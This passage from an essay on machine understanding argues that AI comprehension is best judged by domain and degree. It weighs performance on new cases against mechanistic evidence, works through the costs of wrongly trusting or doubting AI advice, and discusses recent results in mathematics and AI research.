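Many human researchers would also fail to invent such a good method under the same conditions, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand machine learning. But models have fallen short on other tests too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving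 fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Naming the domain and the degree

It is more accurate to say what a model comprehends, and how well, than to answer yes or no. Freeborn measures the degree of understanding by how much stable structure a system has compressed and how many kinds of irrelevant change its predictions hold up under. By that standard, the best models of late 2026 probably understand parts of mathematics very well, some of them better than any person had before. They also understand much of what goes into machine learning research, including why reruns inflate a score, but they are noticeably worse at carrying out a project and judging the value of its results.

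We don't usually divide up understanding so finely when we judge people, because the abilities involved go together in people. We can reasonably expect a mathematician who proves a hard theorem to be able to explain it to a student and to notice a silly mistake in an easier proof. These abilities go together much less reliably in models, which may handle each task by a different mechanism.

A more serious objection is that any system can pass if the domain is narrow enough. For example, the one-layer sorting networks perfectly understand how to sort lists of 16 numbers that aren't too close together. To prevent this, the examiner should choose a domain before the test that people already have some use for, such as sorting. By that standard, the networks only partly understand sorting.

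Even if we attribute understanding by degree, some systems can have none. Block's lookup table can score zero, and Freeborn puts pure memorisation at the bottom of his scale.

A predictor's performance on new cases should normally determine how much comprehension we credit it with, since that is the evidence people can most easily get. Evidence about its mechanisms should override performance when it reveals a shortcut that would explain the success. The ability to teach shouldn't be a requirement. Queloz and Beckmann themselves remark that some of the least comprehensible lectures come from people who understand their subject best, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard. Someone who needs a teacher should assess the predictor's teaching ability separately.

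### The cost of getting it wrong

Suppose a system gives advice that is wrong 1% of the time on familiar cases. An undetected mistake costs $10,000, and an expert can catch every mistake for $200 a case. Relying on the advice alone costs an average of $100 a case, so it isn't worth paying the expert. On unfamiliar cases, the error rate should stay about the same if the system understands the domain, but it might rise to 30% if the system doesn't, and relying on the advice alone would then cost an average of $3,000 a case.

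Someone who wrongly assumes that the system understands therefore loses $2,800 more on each unfamiliar case than they would by paying the expert. Someone who makes the opposite mistake loses only $100, by paying for a check that wasn't worth it. With these numbers, it is much better to err on the side of doubt. But if checking takes almost no effort, as with the Jacobian counterexample, people can use an answer without deciding whether the system understands. In Epoch's experiment, researchers had to check each result carefully, which cancelled some of the benefit of using a machine.

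This calculation leaves out some harms of doubt. Mathematicians who dismissed the Unique Games proof as the output of a mindless search would have less reason to study it, whereas Moshkovitz thinks there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Doubters may also fail to prepare for what AI systems can do. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI began solving major mathematical problems. He complains that some people now respond to each such achievement by naming another that would change their minds. They could avoid this by writing down in advance which results in a given domain would count as comprehension and which would count against it.
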